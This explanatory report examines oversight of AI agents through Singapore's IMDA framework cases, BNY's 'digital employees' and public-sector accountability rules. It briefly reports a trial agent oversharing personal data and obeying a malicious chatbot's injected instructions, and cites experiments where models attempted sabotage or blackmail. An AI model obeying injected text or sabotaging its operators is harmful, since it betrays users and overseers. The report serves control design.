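Other duties also lack a clear holder. Someone has to decide whether the risk that remains after all the limits is acceptable, check whether approvers are doing their job, and stop the agent outside working hours. The framework recommends all of this to "organisations" without assigning it to a group. It also has no equivalent of the independent assurance role in the EU Code. MDDI (2026) told Parliament in August that the framework calls for "designated oversight roles", but the framework's list of four groups includes none.

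In one of the new cases, PwC Singapore uses agents to draft sections of internal reports. Each use has an owner who remains accountable for it and for ensuring suitable human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the application, and subject specialists review each draft before anyone relies on it. A company that copied this arrangement would have an accountable owner and a reviewer, but it would still need a rota for supervising an agent that works around the clock.

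### Approval checkpoints and checks on the approvers

IMDA recommends approval checkpoints for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may also set their own checkpoints, for instance for purchases above a certain price. Each approval request should be short and make the risk clear. For a high-risk action, the approver might have to write a reason before accepting or rejecting it.

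How strictly to read "irreversible" is less clear. The framework's examples include making payments and sending messages, and MDDI told Parliament in May that organisations should not allow irreversible actions without human review. Read literally, this would require a person to approve every $8 refund and every message to a customer. But the framework also describes a level of oversight where only payments above a set amount need approval. A threshold is more workable, and it moves most of the responsibility to whoever chose the amount.

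Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, is an example of an agent with default checkpoints. It can read files freely but needs approval to change them, and that approval lasts for one session. It also needs approval to fetch something from the web or run a command. Separate rules determine whether it can use outside tools freely, only with approval, or not at all. Approval for a command can be permanent, covering that command or the whole project. This is odd, since a command can do far more damage than an edit to one file. Tencent partly addresses this risk with a monitor that requires new approval when a previously approved command includes a suspicious addition.

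CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. In Tencent's example, the agent's command backs up a database, and CodeBuddy describes this as a "read-only operation" that will not modify the original. The command does leave the original unchanged, but it also creates a complete second copy of the data, which matters a great deal if the database holds medical records. A developer who relies on the explanation will consider only the risks included in it.

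Users or their organisations can loosen the defaults for low-risk projects, which Tencent presents as a way to reduce alert fatigue. If individual developers make that choice, those who find the checkpoints most annoying can remove them. The organisation should probably set minimum restrictions that users can tighten but not loosen.

Version 1.0 recommended regular audits of human oversight but did not explain what to measure. In version 1.5, IMDA suggests measuring how often people reject or change what the agent proposes (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. A low override rate or very fast responses may mean that people are approving proposals without reading them. Companies can also look for approvers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

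These numbers are ambiguous without an estimate of how often the agent is wrong. Suppose the team leader reviews 400 refunds in a month and rejects two. Her override rate is 0.5% whether those two were the only bad ones or there were 20 and she missed 18. To find out which, a colleague could recheck 100 of the 398 refunds she approved. If she missed 18, the sample would contain four or five of them on average.

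Under version 1.5, the system should also refuse an action if it needs approval and the supervisor is unreachable, or if it is a new kind of action that no policy covers. If the shop's team leader is ill, for example, a $400 refund waits until Monday. The delay may annoy the customer, but the shop can still put it right.

### Three tickets at Dayos

Tiered autonomy means giving an agent more or less freedom depending on the risk of the work. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, applies this to the agent that handles its employees' IT support requests. Before launch, it scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The last criterion is a useful addition to IMDA's list of risk factors.

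For example, an accountant who forgets her password submits a Tier 1 ticket, a category that covers about 60% of tickets. The agent proposes a reset, and the ticket closes once the accountant confirms it. No engineer is involved, though a reviewer later audits a selection of such cases.

In the next example, expense claims have stopped reaching the accounting system. This is a failed connection between two programs, which belongs to Tier 2, the category for about 30% of tickets. The agent reads the logs, queries both systems and identifies a probable cause, such as an expired key. It writes a summary and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before anything changes.

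Finally, a developer wants permission to alter the live customer database. Permission changes belong to Tier 3, the remaining 10%, along with security changes and new software releases. The agent only passes the ticket to a person.

The tiers can overlap. Dayos puts "access requests" in Tier 1 and "permission modifications" in Tier 3, but granting someone access usually means modifying a permission. If the accountant asks to see the payroll folder, her request could plausibly go to either tier, so it might be handled without an engineer or entirely by one. The agent sorts the tickets, so if it misreads one, a dangerous request can get past the checkpoint. The safest remedy is to give the agent a login that cannot make Tier 3 changes, so that a wrongly sorted ticket fails. Dayos does not say whether its agent has such a login.

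The claim that every Tier 1 action is reversible also needs qualifying. An impostor who asks for the accountant's password to be reset is also the person who confirms the reset. The company can reset the password again, but it cannot recall files the impostor has already copied. The "biweekly" audits, whether twice a week or every two weeks, come after the damage. An identity check before the reset would help more than more frequent audits.

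The drug maker MSD, which has 75,000 employees, assigns tiers to whole agents instead of tasks. Agents in the lower tiers go through a light review, middle tiers require an impact assessment, and higher tiers may also require testing and a review by the company's systems architects. MSD will not enable the highest tiers until software can enforce its policies while the agent runs. Assigning tiers to whole agents is easier to administer across a large company, but Dayos's method allows finer distinctions, since the same agent can reset a password on its own and wait for an engineer on the next ticket.

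### Widening access and informing users

Tests before launch cannot reproduce every situation an agent will meet, so IMDA recommends expanding an agent's use gradually, by adding users, tools or systems. GovTech did this with coding agents. In October 2025 it gave two of them, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, to its own employees only. Employees could use them on lower-risk systems but could not connect the agents to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. GovTech added Claude Code in April 2026.

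During this first phase, GovTech built central logging and monitoring, and a controlled way to connect approved tools. The second phase was just beginning when IMDA published the case. It extends the agents to developers in other agencies, and later to outside vendors and contractors. The design tool Figma is the first approved connection.

GovTech also let users run agents in a sandbox, an enclosed part of the computer where some commands need no approval because they can do little harm outside it. This replaces many small human decisions with one technical limit, and probably improves the remaining decisions, since people can give each request more attention when there are fewer of them. However, GovTech's reported lessons from the first phase mostly concern convenience, such as network settings and complicated installation. The case mentions no standard that the agents had to meet before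 the second phase could start, such as a maximum number of harmful commands. Without such a standard, a rollout can move to the next phase on schedule even if the agents have not proved safe enough.

The last part of the framework concerns users. People who deal with an agent should know that it is an agent, what it may do, how it uses their data and which person to contact if something goes wrong. Those who work with it every day also need training, including enough practice at the underlying job to take over when the agent fails.

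Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, describes how it informs users about the agents it uses internally. One agent helps to screen job candidates and another schedules interviews. Workday tells users in the interface that they are dealing with AI, and lists what each agent can and cannot do in factsheets. The screening agent can compare candidates with the job's requirements, but it cannot make hiring decisions or start changes to employees' records. It gives reasons for each recommendation, along with the data it considered and any uncertainty.

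Those reasons help a recruiter spot an obvious mistake, such as a missed qualification. They are weaker evidence of why the agent ranked one candidate above another, because a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, as IMDA warns elsewhere in the framework. A recruiter who reads only the top ten applications has also let the agent decide most of the outcome, whatever the factsheet says about hiring decisions. Workday's case does not mention a human contact, although the framework recommends one.

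### The "green light" and the order of steps

In the summary of version 1.0, IMDA wrote that an organisation should take steps to ensure human accountability once the "green light" is given for deployment. Read literally, this is the wrong order, because the shop could approve the refund agent and connect it to the payment system before looking for a supervisor. Version 1.5 keeps the wording in the summary and in the main text, where IMDA calls for "immediate" steps.

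The rest of the framework suggests otherwise. IMDA places the identity rules in the part on limiting risk, which comes before the green light, so an accountable party should already exist by then. Tests before launch should check that the agent asks for approval when it has to, which is difficult without deciding who approves. The green light may also mean permission to begin a project, since design and development come after it in the framework's sequence. If so, accountability comes early enough.

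So the wording is probably careless rather than a deliberate choice to postpone accountability. It still matters, because busy executives may read only the summary, and nothing elsewhere requires a company to name the people responsible before it launches an agent. Version 1.5 describes the four parts as an iterative process, but its example is a company reassessing risk after an anomaly, when the agent is already running. The framework could close this gap by forbidding live credentials until the agent's owner and supervisor have accepted their roles, and companies can already add that rule to their own policies.

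### Evidence of results

The cases show that companies can build these controls, but they contain very little evidence that the controls prevent harm. Dayos reports that it replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It gives no error rate for any tier and no count of the tickets its agent sorted wrongly. Cyber Sierra, another company in the framework, reports that its agent cut the time needed to complete a security questionnaire from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes, but it does not say how many answers were correct. The Tencent, GovTech and Workday cases include no outcome figures.

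The companies also had reasons to present themselves well. Dayos used a press release, CIO Dive's *Singapore IMDA Defines What Qualifies as Agentic AI* (2026), to announce its inclusion. The release describes the framework as a government-issued standard for what counts as truly agentic, although the framework acknowledges that no agreed definition exists.

The most informative results come from a trial by Google and three Singapore agencies, because it reports failures. Companies can use these to decide what to fix, which they could not do with a figure for money saved. The trial tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. When helping with applications for social assistance, the agent often included personal details the application did not need. According to its logs, it sometimes judged them relevant or assumed that it had to pass on everything it had received.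 In another test, a malicious chatbot told the agent to visit arbitrary web addresses, and it sometimes did.

Better evidence may come from two developments on 14 October. IMDA released a testing kit that checks which tools an agent used, what information it accessed, and whether it kept within its permissions, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that a scheme to accredit AI testing firms came out the same day. An accredited tester could, for example, send Dayos's agent 200 ambiguous access requests and publish how many reached the right tier.

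## BNY's "digital employees" and their human managers

Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) gives some of its AI agents a login, an employee number and a human manager, and calls them "digital employees". The bank moves $2.5 trillion in transactions a day, according to Microsoft, one of its suppliers, so a mistake by one of these agents could cost far more than any mistake by the shop's refund agent.

A digital employee can combine several agents. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* explains that BNY gives such a group a login and an email address so that it can use the bank's systems as a person would. If the agents share that login, the bank's records also need to identify which agent took each action.

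*Digital Workers Have Arrived in Banking* (Bousquette, 2025) describes BNY's first two types of digital employee. One repaired security weaknesses in software, and the other validated payment instructions. The bank ran a few dozen copies of each and assigned every copy to one team so that none had broad access to the company's information, an application of the principle of least privilege.

That separation may have become harder to maintain. El Economista's *Bancos de Wall Street aceleran uso de asistentes digitales* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the digital employees could communicate with one another. An agent that cannot open another team's records might still obtain their contents from that team's agent. A bank whose agents can communicate has to limit what they share with each other as well as what each can open.

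### From an idea to a working agent

Three groups oversee new uses of AI at BNY, according to OpenAI (2025), another of the bank's suppliers. One of them, the data use review board, considers proposals and includes members from areas such as privacy, cybersecurity, engineering, intellectual property and supplier relations. For a payments agent, they might ask which client data it will read and whether an outside mapping service may receive the addresses.

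The AI release board, which includes similar teams and some others, reviews a project again before it goes into production. The second review is useful because projects change during development. For example, an agent that was proposed to read only an address may be reading the whole payment record by the time it is ready.

The Enterprise AI Council provides senior oversight and keeps policy consistent across the bank. It receives information from the data use review board every day and evaluates uses that are new or could have a high impact.

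These reviews are part of a sixteen-step process, which BNY displays on a wall of monitors at its New York headquarters. Microsoft describes the process as a mixture of review boards, compliance checks and evaluations of model risk, meaning the risk that a model's errors lead to bad decisions or losses. Microsoft does not list the steps or say how many proposals fail at each one. Sixteen steps could mean a demanding review or many people approving the same document. Knowing the share of proposals stopped or changed would help an outsider tell which. It would also help to know at which step a named manager accepts responsibility.

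BNY exercises much of its control through software rather than meetings. Employees build and use agents on Eliza, the bank's internal AI platform, which applies the same permissions and security rules to every model and records how people use it. Employees must complete training before using Eliza. At first, they could build agents only for themselves, but certain teams can now share an agent with up to ten colleagues.

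By December 2025, 20,000 employees were building agents this way. No committee could examine all those agents closely, so the limit of ten colleagues partly replaces committee review by keeping a bad agent's effects small.

BNY is also exploring a tool that would record an employee doing a task and draft instructions for a digital employee to take it over. Work that once took weeks would take about an hour. If the tool succeeds, proposals could reach the review boards much faster than their members can read them, and managers may press the bank to shorten the review process.

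### Correcting one payment

BNY's payments staff used to fix thousands of errors a day by hand, such as missing country codes and malformed addresses. The bank tried conventional automation, in which programs followed a script through every screen, but maintaining the scripts took so much effort that staff were in effect doing two jobs. In spring 2025 Rachel Lewis, who runs payment operations, and her team worked with engineers on an agent for one narrow part of the task.

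Suppose a client wants to pay a supplier in York, but the payment has no valid country code. The agent then takes four steps:

1. It reads the supplier's address in the payment.
2. It sends the address to a mapping service to determine whether this York is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia.
3. It validates the country code.
4. It submits the corrected payment to a person for review.

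The agent prepares the correction and a person approves it, which is separation of duties. The bank kept the task this narrow because a misrouted payment can freeze a billion-dollar transfer and a narrow task is easier to audit.

Review is least reliable when the agent's answer is plausible but wrong. If the address gives only a common street name and "York", a mapping service might return the best-known York, in England. A reviewer who sees the British code already filled in has little reason to question it. To catch the mistake, she would need to see the original address, the other possible matches and the country of the bank receiving the money.

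BNY can also trace mistakes afterwards. Michael Demissie, its head of applied AI, says in Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* that the bank can audit every action and logs the rationale for it. The log of actions is probably more useful than the logged reasons, which, like those of Workday's screening agent, may not be the real ones.

Microsoft reports that validating a payment now takes under 30 seconds, down from five or six minutes. If that includes the human review, the reviewer has less than half a minute to notice an error such as York being in the wrong country. If the review takes additional time, the saving in staff time is smaller than it appears.

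Open investigations in payments also fell by nearly 80%, but this does not show that the agent makes fewer errors than people did, because the number open also depends on how long each investigation lasts. If 100 begin each day and each takes five days, about 500 are open. If staff start closing them in one day, about 100 are open, a fall of 80%, although just as many payments went wrong. Faster investigations are good for clients, but a bank deciding whether to give the agent more authority needs to know how many of its corrections were wrong and how many of those the reviewers missed.

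### What the manager sees and does

*Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) quotes Robin Vince, BNY's chief executive, describing the manager's job with the example of an agent nicknamed Payment Pete. He says the manager is responsible for training the agent, checking its quality and making sure it does the right things, much as in a performance review. Managers also assign tasks and watch a live dashboard showing how many items the agent has processed, how long each took, which transactions it missed and whether reviewers approved its work.

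Lewis oversaw nine digital employees and thousands of people in February 2026, according to Picker and Shah's CNBC report, *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps*. With that many staff, she cannot personally check each corrected address. In practice she is closer to an accountable owner, while the reviewers who approve individual payments do the daily work of a human supervisor. "Manager" can mean either job, so a company that copies BNY should write down which one it means.

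The same arrangement applies to other tasks. When a fund manager in Hong Kong emails at 2 a.m. New York time to ask why a transfer has not settled, another digital employee collects the records and drafts a reply for a human manager to review before it is sent. The coding agent writes a fix and sends it to its manager for approval.

The dashboard can be hard to interpret. In one episode, the payments team noticed that reviewers were sending back some of the agent's responses, but concluded that the responses were not wrong and that the reviewers were used to the old way of working. The team responded with what Microsoft calls coaching, recalibration and retraining, as it would with a new hire.

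The team may well have been right, but a team that wants its agent to succeed has a reason to blame the reviewers. If it persuades them to return fewer cases, the approval rate will rise even if the agent has not improved. Someone outside the team should recheck a sample of the returned cases before anyone retrains the reviewers or the agent.

A similar conflict can arise when BNY creates an agent. Lewis says that the employee who suggests a digital employee gets the opportunity to build it, according to Business Chief's *BNY CEO*. This makes good use of the knowledge of people who do the work, but someone other than the builder should decide whether the agent is ready.

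### The planned Digital Employee Agency

BNY's talent department is developing a "Digital Employee Agency", a formal process for deciding whether a piece of work needs an employee, a contractor or a digital employee. Managers would describe the work, and the system would recommend one of the three. The agency would also handle onboarding, scorecards and the structured offboarding of digital employees when better versions exist.

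Offboarding may be the most valuable part, since an agent nobody uses can keep a working login for years. The process should cancel the agent's credentials, transfer any unfinished cases and keep its records for later investigations. It should also cover unsafe agents, which BNY may have to remove within minutes and before any replacement exists.

The scorecards could encourage the wrong behaviour if they mainly reward volume and speed, which are easiest to measure. A payments agent that guesses at every ambiguous address would process more payments than one that passes the doubtful ones to a person. Counting wrong corrections and giving credit for justified escalations would give the people who adjust the agent less reason to let it guess.

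### How many there are, and who says so

Published counts of BNY's digital employees differ slightly. Axios reported more than 100 in October 2025, and Picker and Shah gave 134 in February 2026. In March, Ben Harrison, an executive at the bank's Pershing business, said 160, according to The Daily Upside's *Agentic AI Arrives in Advisor Offices*. But the bank reported roughly 140 with its first-quarter results on 16 April, according to PYMNTS's *BNY's AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026), and Microsoft says "nearly 140".

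Harrison may have been quoting a different number. In May, Forrester counted more than 130 digital employees and, separately, more than 160 "AI solutions", a broader category that includes tools without their own login.

It is also unclear what the bank counts as one digital employee. Forrester says the bank had 70 digital employees less than a year earlier. Bousquette had found only two types at that time, with a few dozen copies of each, so the 70 probably included copies. If the later figures do too, the 134 digital employees could be doing far fewer than 134 different jobs.

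Most of this information comes from BNY or from companies that do business with it. Microsoft and OpenAI sell BNY technology and published their accounts as customer stories. Forrester, a research firm that sells advice on AI strategy, worked with the bank for months. The news reports rely largely on interviews with BNY's executives. These sources are good evidence that the logins, managers and review boards exist, but weaker evidence of how well they work. None describes a payment an agent sent to the wrong country, a digital employee the bank had to stop, or a proposal the boards rejected, though a bank with more than 100 agents has probably had some of these.

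On the July 2026 earnings call, a Wells Fargo analyst asked twice about the financial benefits of AI. Vince replied that the bank was getting a return but that it did not publish specific figures, according to Benzinga's *Bank of New York Mellon Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Neither he nor the finance chief gave a new count of digital employees or any error rates.

The number of human employees had fallen 7% in a year. The finance chief attributed the fall to everything the bank was doing rather than to a target, and in January he had said that an earlier decline had little to do with AI so far. The fall is therefore poor evidence of what the agents achieve, although some agents do jobs that people did a year earlier.

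### Employees, insiders or software

The case for treating agents like staff is mainly practical, because a bank already knows how to issue a login, limit it, assign a manager and require a second signature. OpenAI reports that BNY extended its existing legal and compliance processes to AI instead of inventing new ones. When the processes are familiar, employees know whom to ask and auditors know what to look for.

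Derek Waldron, JPMorgan Chase's chief analytics officer, took the comparison less literally. He told Bousquette that "digital employees" was a helpful model for business people, but he regarded agents as fundamentally different from both employees and traditional software. He thought they might need their own kind of access management, and that how much access to give an agent should be decided case by case.

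Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued on 10 October 2026 that companies should treat AI models as insider risks, like people whose legitimate access lets them do serious damage. His reason was that any capable actor with access to important systems "can make mistakes or be compromised"; he did not claim that models are malicious (Financial Express, *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models*).

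Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella wants companies to assume from the start that a model is compromised, and to make sure that an authorised person can stop it mid-task (Mijares Torres, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI*). He would also separate intelligence from authority. For example, a model might recommend a transaction but be unable to approve or execute it (Business Standard, *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls*). BNY's payments agent already works this way.

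Nadella's comparison is safer for designing controls, because a manager who thinks of an agent as a promising new colleague may relax too soon. Microsoft also has an interest in arguing that customers must contain AI themselves, since it supplies AI to them. But customers would need these controls even if suppliers did everything right, because only the bank can decide who may release its payments.

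In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about US government agencies. They summarise an insider risk as requiring authorised access and actions that could cause damage, whether or not anyone intended harm. AI models can meet both conditions. Some of their evidence comes from experiments in which models attempted sabotage or blackmail, and they acknowledge that behaviour in such tests may not predict behaviour in real use.

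They point out that many existing rules define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel", so programmes for detecting insider threats may not cover AI at all. A bank that extends old policies to new agents could have the same gap. If its monitoring rules apply to "employees", someone should check whether they cover Payment Pete's login.

### Staff practices that carry over

Organisations can adapt employee vetting to agents by replacing checks on a candidate's history with tests. Pistillo and colleagues propose adversarial tests, which try to provoke harmful behaviour in the circumstances where the model will work. For the payments agent, testers could prepare 500 addresses with known answers, including ambiguous ones and some containing hidden instructions. They could repeat the test after every change to the agent, which is more testing than most employees would accept.

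The bank can also monitor agents and remove their access, as it can with human employees, and often more easily. It can log an agent's every action, set out in advance which behaviour leads to suspension, and stop the agent halfway through a task without a disciplinary hearing.

Separation of duties needs adjusting for AI agents because two agents with different names may run on the same model and make the same mistake, whereas two clerks checking each other's work use separate judgement. According to NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026), Nadella proposes that no model verify its own work and that a different model or an independent mechanism check high-impact recommendations. Different models can still miss the same errors, so for large payments a person should still perform one of the two duties.

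Performance reviews are useful for measuring errors and deciding what to change. A poor review can lead engineers to rewrite an agent's instructions or reduce its access.

### Where the comparison fails

A clerk who passes a suspicious payment risks her job, her reputation and possibly prosecution, but an agent isn't deterred by such risks because it has no salary or career to lose and cannot be sued. Controls that depend partly on fear of the consequences, such as a signed promise to follow the rules, are therefore less effective for agents. Technical limits have to replace the missing deterrent, and the company and the people who run the agent have to bear the consequences.

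Copies of an agent share its mistakes. If one clerk in a team of 30 believes that every payment to "Georgia" goes to the American state, about one in 30 of those payments is at risk, compared with all of them if the team is 30 copies of an agent with that belief. For the same reason, a manager learns little more from seeing 30 copies agree than from one copy's answer.

A good record is also weaker evidence for trusting an agent than for trusting a human employee. A company can replace the model inside an agent overnight and keep the nickname and employee number, so the agent that handled payments well last year may be running on a different model this year. BNY's platform can run models from several suppliers, which makes such changes easier. After a change of model, an agent should have to pass at least the original tests again before it regains its authority.

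Even without a change, an agent's good work on familiar cases predicts its later work less reliably than a person's would. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that language models can be sensitive to small changes in wording and often misstate their confidence. Misstated confidence weakens escalation. BNY wanted its digital employees to contact their managers about issues they could not solve, but an agent that is confidently wrong about York does not contact its manager.

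Human job descriptions can also be a poor guide to what an agent should have access to. dan smith 2, a commenter on an online forum, argues that companies give people broad roles partly because someone who had to repeat one step 1,000 times, and request permission each time, would quit. An agent wouldn't quit, so the bank can divide its work into smaller parts with narrower permissions. The first version of the payments agent was close to this. The more recent digital employees have roughly two dozen skills each, according to Business Insider's *BNY's CEO on the firm's newest crop of managers*. Their roles look more like ordinary jobs, and an attacker who compromised a single login could do more damage.

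The label "digital employee" can also confuse people about who is responsible. Business Insider describes the agents as "held accountable for their work with performance reviews", but the same article also says that their managers are accountable. If a client's money goes to the wrong country, only the managers can be accountable in the sense that matters to the client.

BNY's own description is clearer because Vince makes a human manager responsible. The risk is that a busy team later writes "Payment Pete selected the wrong country" in an incident report and closes the case. That sentence may be right about where the error began, but it leaves out who approved the correction, who chose the mapping service and who decided that the agent was ready. A simple precaution is to let staff enter an agent's name under "cause" but require a person's name under "responsible".

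## Public agencies: central control units or operating departments

At BNY, central boards review a digital employee before it starts work, and a manager in the business monitors it afterwards. Public agencies also have to divide this work, but separate units, far from daily operations, often check their digital projects. An agency can leave the oversight of AI agents with those units or give it to the departments that use them.

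Suppose a city's housing department uses an agent to handle applications for rent support. The agent reads each application, looks up the applicant's income in the tax department's records and prepares a decision for a caseworker to approve.

### Six interviews with German officials

*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) compares the oversight that AI agents need with the oversight that public agencies already have. After a literature review, Schmitz interviewed six German officials for about 30 minutes each in February and March 2025. They worked at three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency.

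The researchers hypothesised that existing structures only partly suit agents. Public agencies usually divide work among specialised units, which deal with each other largely through formal approvals. The researchers expected some new tasks to fit this pattern. They also expected that governing an agent as a whole would change who does the checking, when, and where in the organisation.

The officials described separate units or individuals who reviewed projects for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and could veto them. Well-established controls generally existed only where the law required them, and just one official mentioned an AI body with formal authority. Project teams consulted the reviewers at particular moments, such as when a project began or used a new kind of data. Agencies generally did not treat oversight as ongoing work after a project was approved.

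Relations between project teams and reviewers were often adversarial. A review could force a team to redefine its project several times, and some officials admitted to "self-censorship", cutting back their plans before the reviewers saw them. This may stop some reckless ideas as well as useful ones, but the reviewers can't tell which because they never see the ideas that were dropped. Officials reported better results where reviewers joined a project's steering team, or where AI specialists from different units formed informal networks.

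### Why supervision moves to the departments

A data protection officer might get five questions a year about an ordinary software project. If the rent agent handles 300 applications a day and 2% of them lead to a question, the officer would get six questions a day, or about 1,500 a year. At an hour each, questions about this one agent would take up most of the officer's working time, and applicants would have to wait for the answers.

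Schmitz and colleagues conclude that much of the oversight must therefore move to the departments that use agents, and most of the officials agreed. A caseworker can also spot problems that a central reviewer would miss, such as July wages that are a poor guide to a seasonal worker's income for the rest of the year.

The caseworker used to decide cases herself. Now she has to check the agent's decisions, notice when its mistakes form a pattern, help design its tests and know when to stop it. The officials said staff outside digital units generally had few digital skills and heavy workloads, and saw such extra duties as a burden. If the housing department adds supervision to her job without removing other work, she will probably rush her approvals.

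Working alongside the agent may also affect how the caseworker uses her own discretion, which is one reason the researchers think some central oversight must remain. They favour central coordination, with departments doing the daily work. Specialist units could still run pre-launch tests and occasional audits, while monitoring and evaluation need people who understand both the work and the technology. The researchers also recommend designing the supervision screens with the staff who will use them. The caseworker needs a message that a payslip is missing, for example, rather than a technical error score.

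The argument is weaker if a standing rule can answer most of the questions. The central unit could decide once that every applicant with irregular income goes to a caseworker, and the software could apply that rule 1,500 times. The department would still handle the cases, but the central unit would keep control of the policy.

### What the interviews cannot show

Schmitz and colleagues describe their evidence for the hypothesis as strong, but six interviews are too few to support that claim. All six officials volunteered from a course that Schmitz coordinated. Most people on the course did not volunteer, often because of privacy or information security concerns, so the most cautious agencies may be missing. The researchers did not assess whether more interviews would have raised new themes. They published no quotations, to protect confidentiality, so readers cannot check how they interpreted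 the answers.

The officials worked in AI-related roles, which may have affected their view of the reviewers. A data protection officer might say that she used the same delay to discover that a project was unlawful.

The larger limitation is that the interviews mostly recorded expectations about agents. The interviewer explained what an agent was and then asked what would have to change. The study describes no official who was supervising an agent, and it measures no errors, delays or communication costs. It therefore cannot show that departments catch more mistakes than central units. It also cannot show that steering teams make projects succeed, because well-run projects may be more likely to have them. A city could find out more by running the same agent in 20 housing offices, supervising it centrally in only 10 of them, and comparing how many wrong decisions reach applicants in each group.

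### The case for a central unit

Few agencies have enough experts to put one in every department. If a city employs two people who can test an agent properly, it can't divide them among 12 departments. The shortage may be getting worse in the United States. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) reports that 317,000 federal workers left the government in 2025. The government also cut entire digital teams, including the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps. Singapore's GovTech shares its expertise from the centre. It built common logging for coding agents before extending the agents to other agencies.

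A central unit can also set common procedures. Langevin accepts that medical and police agencies face different risks, but argues that this does not justify different standards for assessing risks or granting exemptions. The Department of Homeland Security already had central governance structures and internal reviews, while the much smaller Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency was still developing its procedures. The people the smaller agency supervises need just as much protection from bad AI decisions. The same reasoning applies to departments within one city.

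The third advantage is independence. The housing department wants its agent to work because it has a backlog to clear, and a central reviewer isn't under that pressure. But a central unit can have its own reasons to favour AI. The White House recast agencies' chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates", according to Engadget's *The White House wants federal agencies to maximize the use of 'American AI'*. An officer whose success depends on how much AI the agency adopts is hardly a neutral judge of the rent agent. An auditor who answers to neither the department nor the AI programme should judge it instead.

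### An agent between two departments

Suppose a woman loses her job in March and applies for rent support in April. The tax department's records still show last year's salary, which is above the limit, so the agent prepares a refusal. The caseworker sees "income confirmed by tax records" and approves the refusal.

Every department can defend what it did. The housing department relied on an official record. The tax department's figure was correct for last year, and it had authorised the lookup recorded in its log. The IT department kept the connection running, and the data protection officer had approved the data sharing eight months earlier. Nobody was responsible for checking whether last year's income was the right basis for a decision about this month's rent.

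The caseworker might notice the problem after 40 refusals. She can pause the agent, but she cannot make the tax department add dates to its figures, and the tax department may not know that an agent uses them. The German officials often said that it was difficult to assign responsibility in projects that cross departments. Schmitz and colleagues expect agents to make this worse, because agents connect to databases and tools in different departments.

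The city could make one housing manager responsible for the decision each applicant receives, including any part based on another department's data. The tax department would name a person to explain how old its figures are and to warn the housing department of changes. The central unit would settle disputes between the two departments and test the whole process from application to letter, since neither department sees all of it.

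### Role requirements in the United States and Australia

The American and Australian governments both combine agency-wide roles with responsibility for particular uses of AI. The American requirements are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies. Australia's are in the *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the government on digital policy, and in the supporting *Standard for accountability*.

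| | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Agency-wide role | A chief AI officer promotes AI, advises the agency's head and oversees compliance | One or more accountable officials answer for carrying out the policy |
| Board | Larger agencies need one, with a chair at deputy secretary level and the chief AI officer as vice-chair | The standard requires none, but the chair of an existing body can be the accountable official |
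| Role for a single use | For high-impact uses, a named person signs to accept the risk | Every use within the policy's scope has an accountable use case owner |
| Reports to the centre | A yearly inventory, and notice of any exemption within 30 days | A register every six months, and notice of high-risk uses |

The American boards bring together officials responsible for areas such as cybersecurity, budget, law, privacy and civil rights, much like the steering teams that the German officials praised. However, OMB wants officials at the "lowest appropriate level" to accept the risk of each use, preferably those who answer for its results. In the rent example, that would be the housing manager. Before anyone accepts the risk of a high-impact use, a reviewer who did not help develop the system must comment on the impact assessment. The person accepting the risk must receive those comments,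 so she cannot later claim that she was not told about any weaknesses they identify.

The chief AI officer's role contains a conflict of interest because the same person promotes AI, can exempt a high-impact use from a safeguard, and certifies which limited pilots may go ahead without the minimum practices. It helps that OMB requires written reasons for each exemption and a yearly check that it is still valid, but the officer still makes the decision.

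Much also depends on what counts as "high-impact". OMB applies the term to AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on, for example, someone's rights or access to services. AI can qualify whether or not a person oversees the decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category. OPM's reading relies on an official independently reviewing the AI's output.

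That reading could remove safeguards where they matter most. A housing department could argue that the principal basis for a refusal is the caseworker's approval, not the agent's draft. The agent would then need no impact assessment or independent reviewer under the memorandum, even if the caseworker approved every draft within seconds. An agency that relies on this argument should at least have evidence that its reviewers find and correct mistakes.

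Australia's rules make it easier to find the person responsible for a particular use of AI, but they also let agencies divide that responsibility. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) recommends that agencies consider sharing accountability between business and technology areas. Within the DTA, the owner of an IT system and the executive sponsor of an AI use are jointly responsible. Sharing responsibility makes sense because a housing manager may not understand the software, but the manager and the system's owner may each assume that the other checked the tax figures.

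When one AI system has several uses, the DTA lets an agency treat them as a single complex use or register each one with its own owner. One owner for the whole process would be safer for the city, because separate owners for the income lookup and the rent decision could again leave nobody responsible for the handover between them.

In Australia, the centre receives a lot of information but has limited power over individual uses of AI. Agencies must report high-risk uses, but the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) says this is not meant to stop them from going ahead. In December 2025, the DTA was still finalising the terms of reference for a central committee that would advise on such cases.

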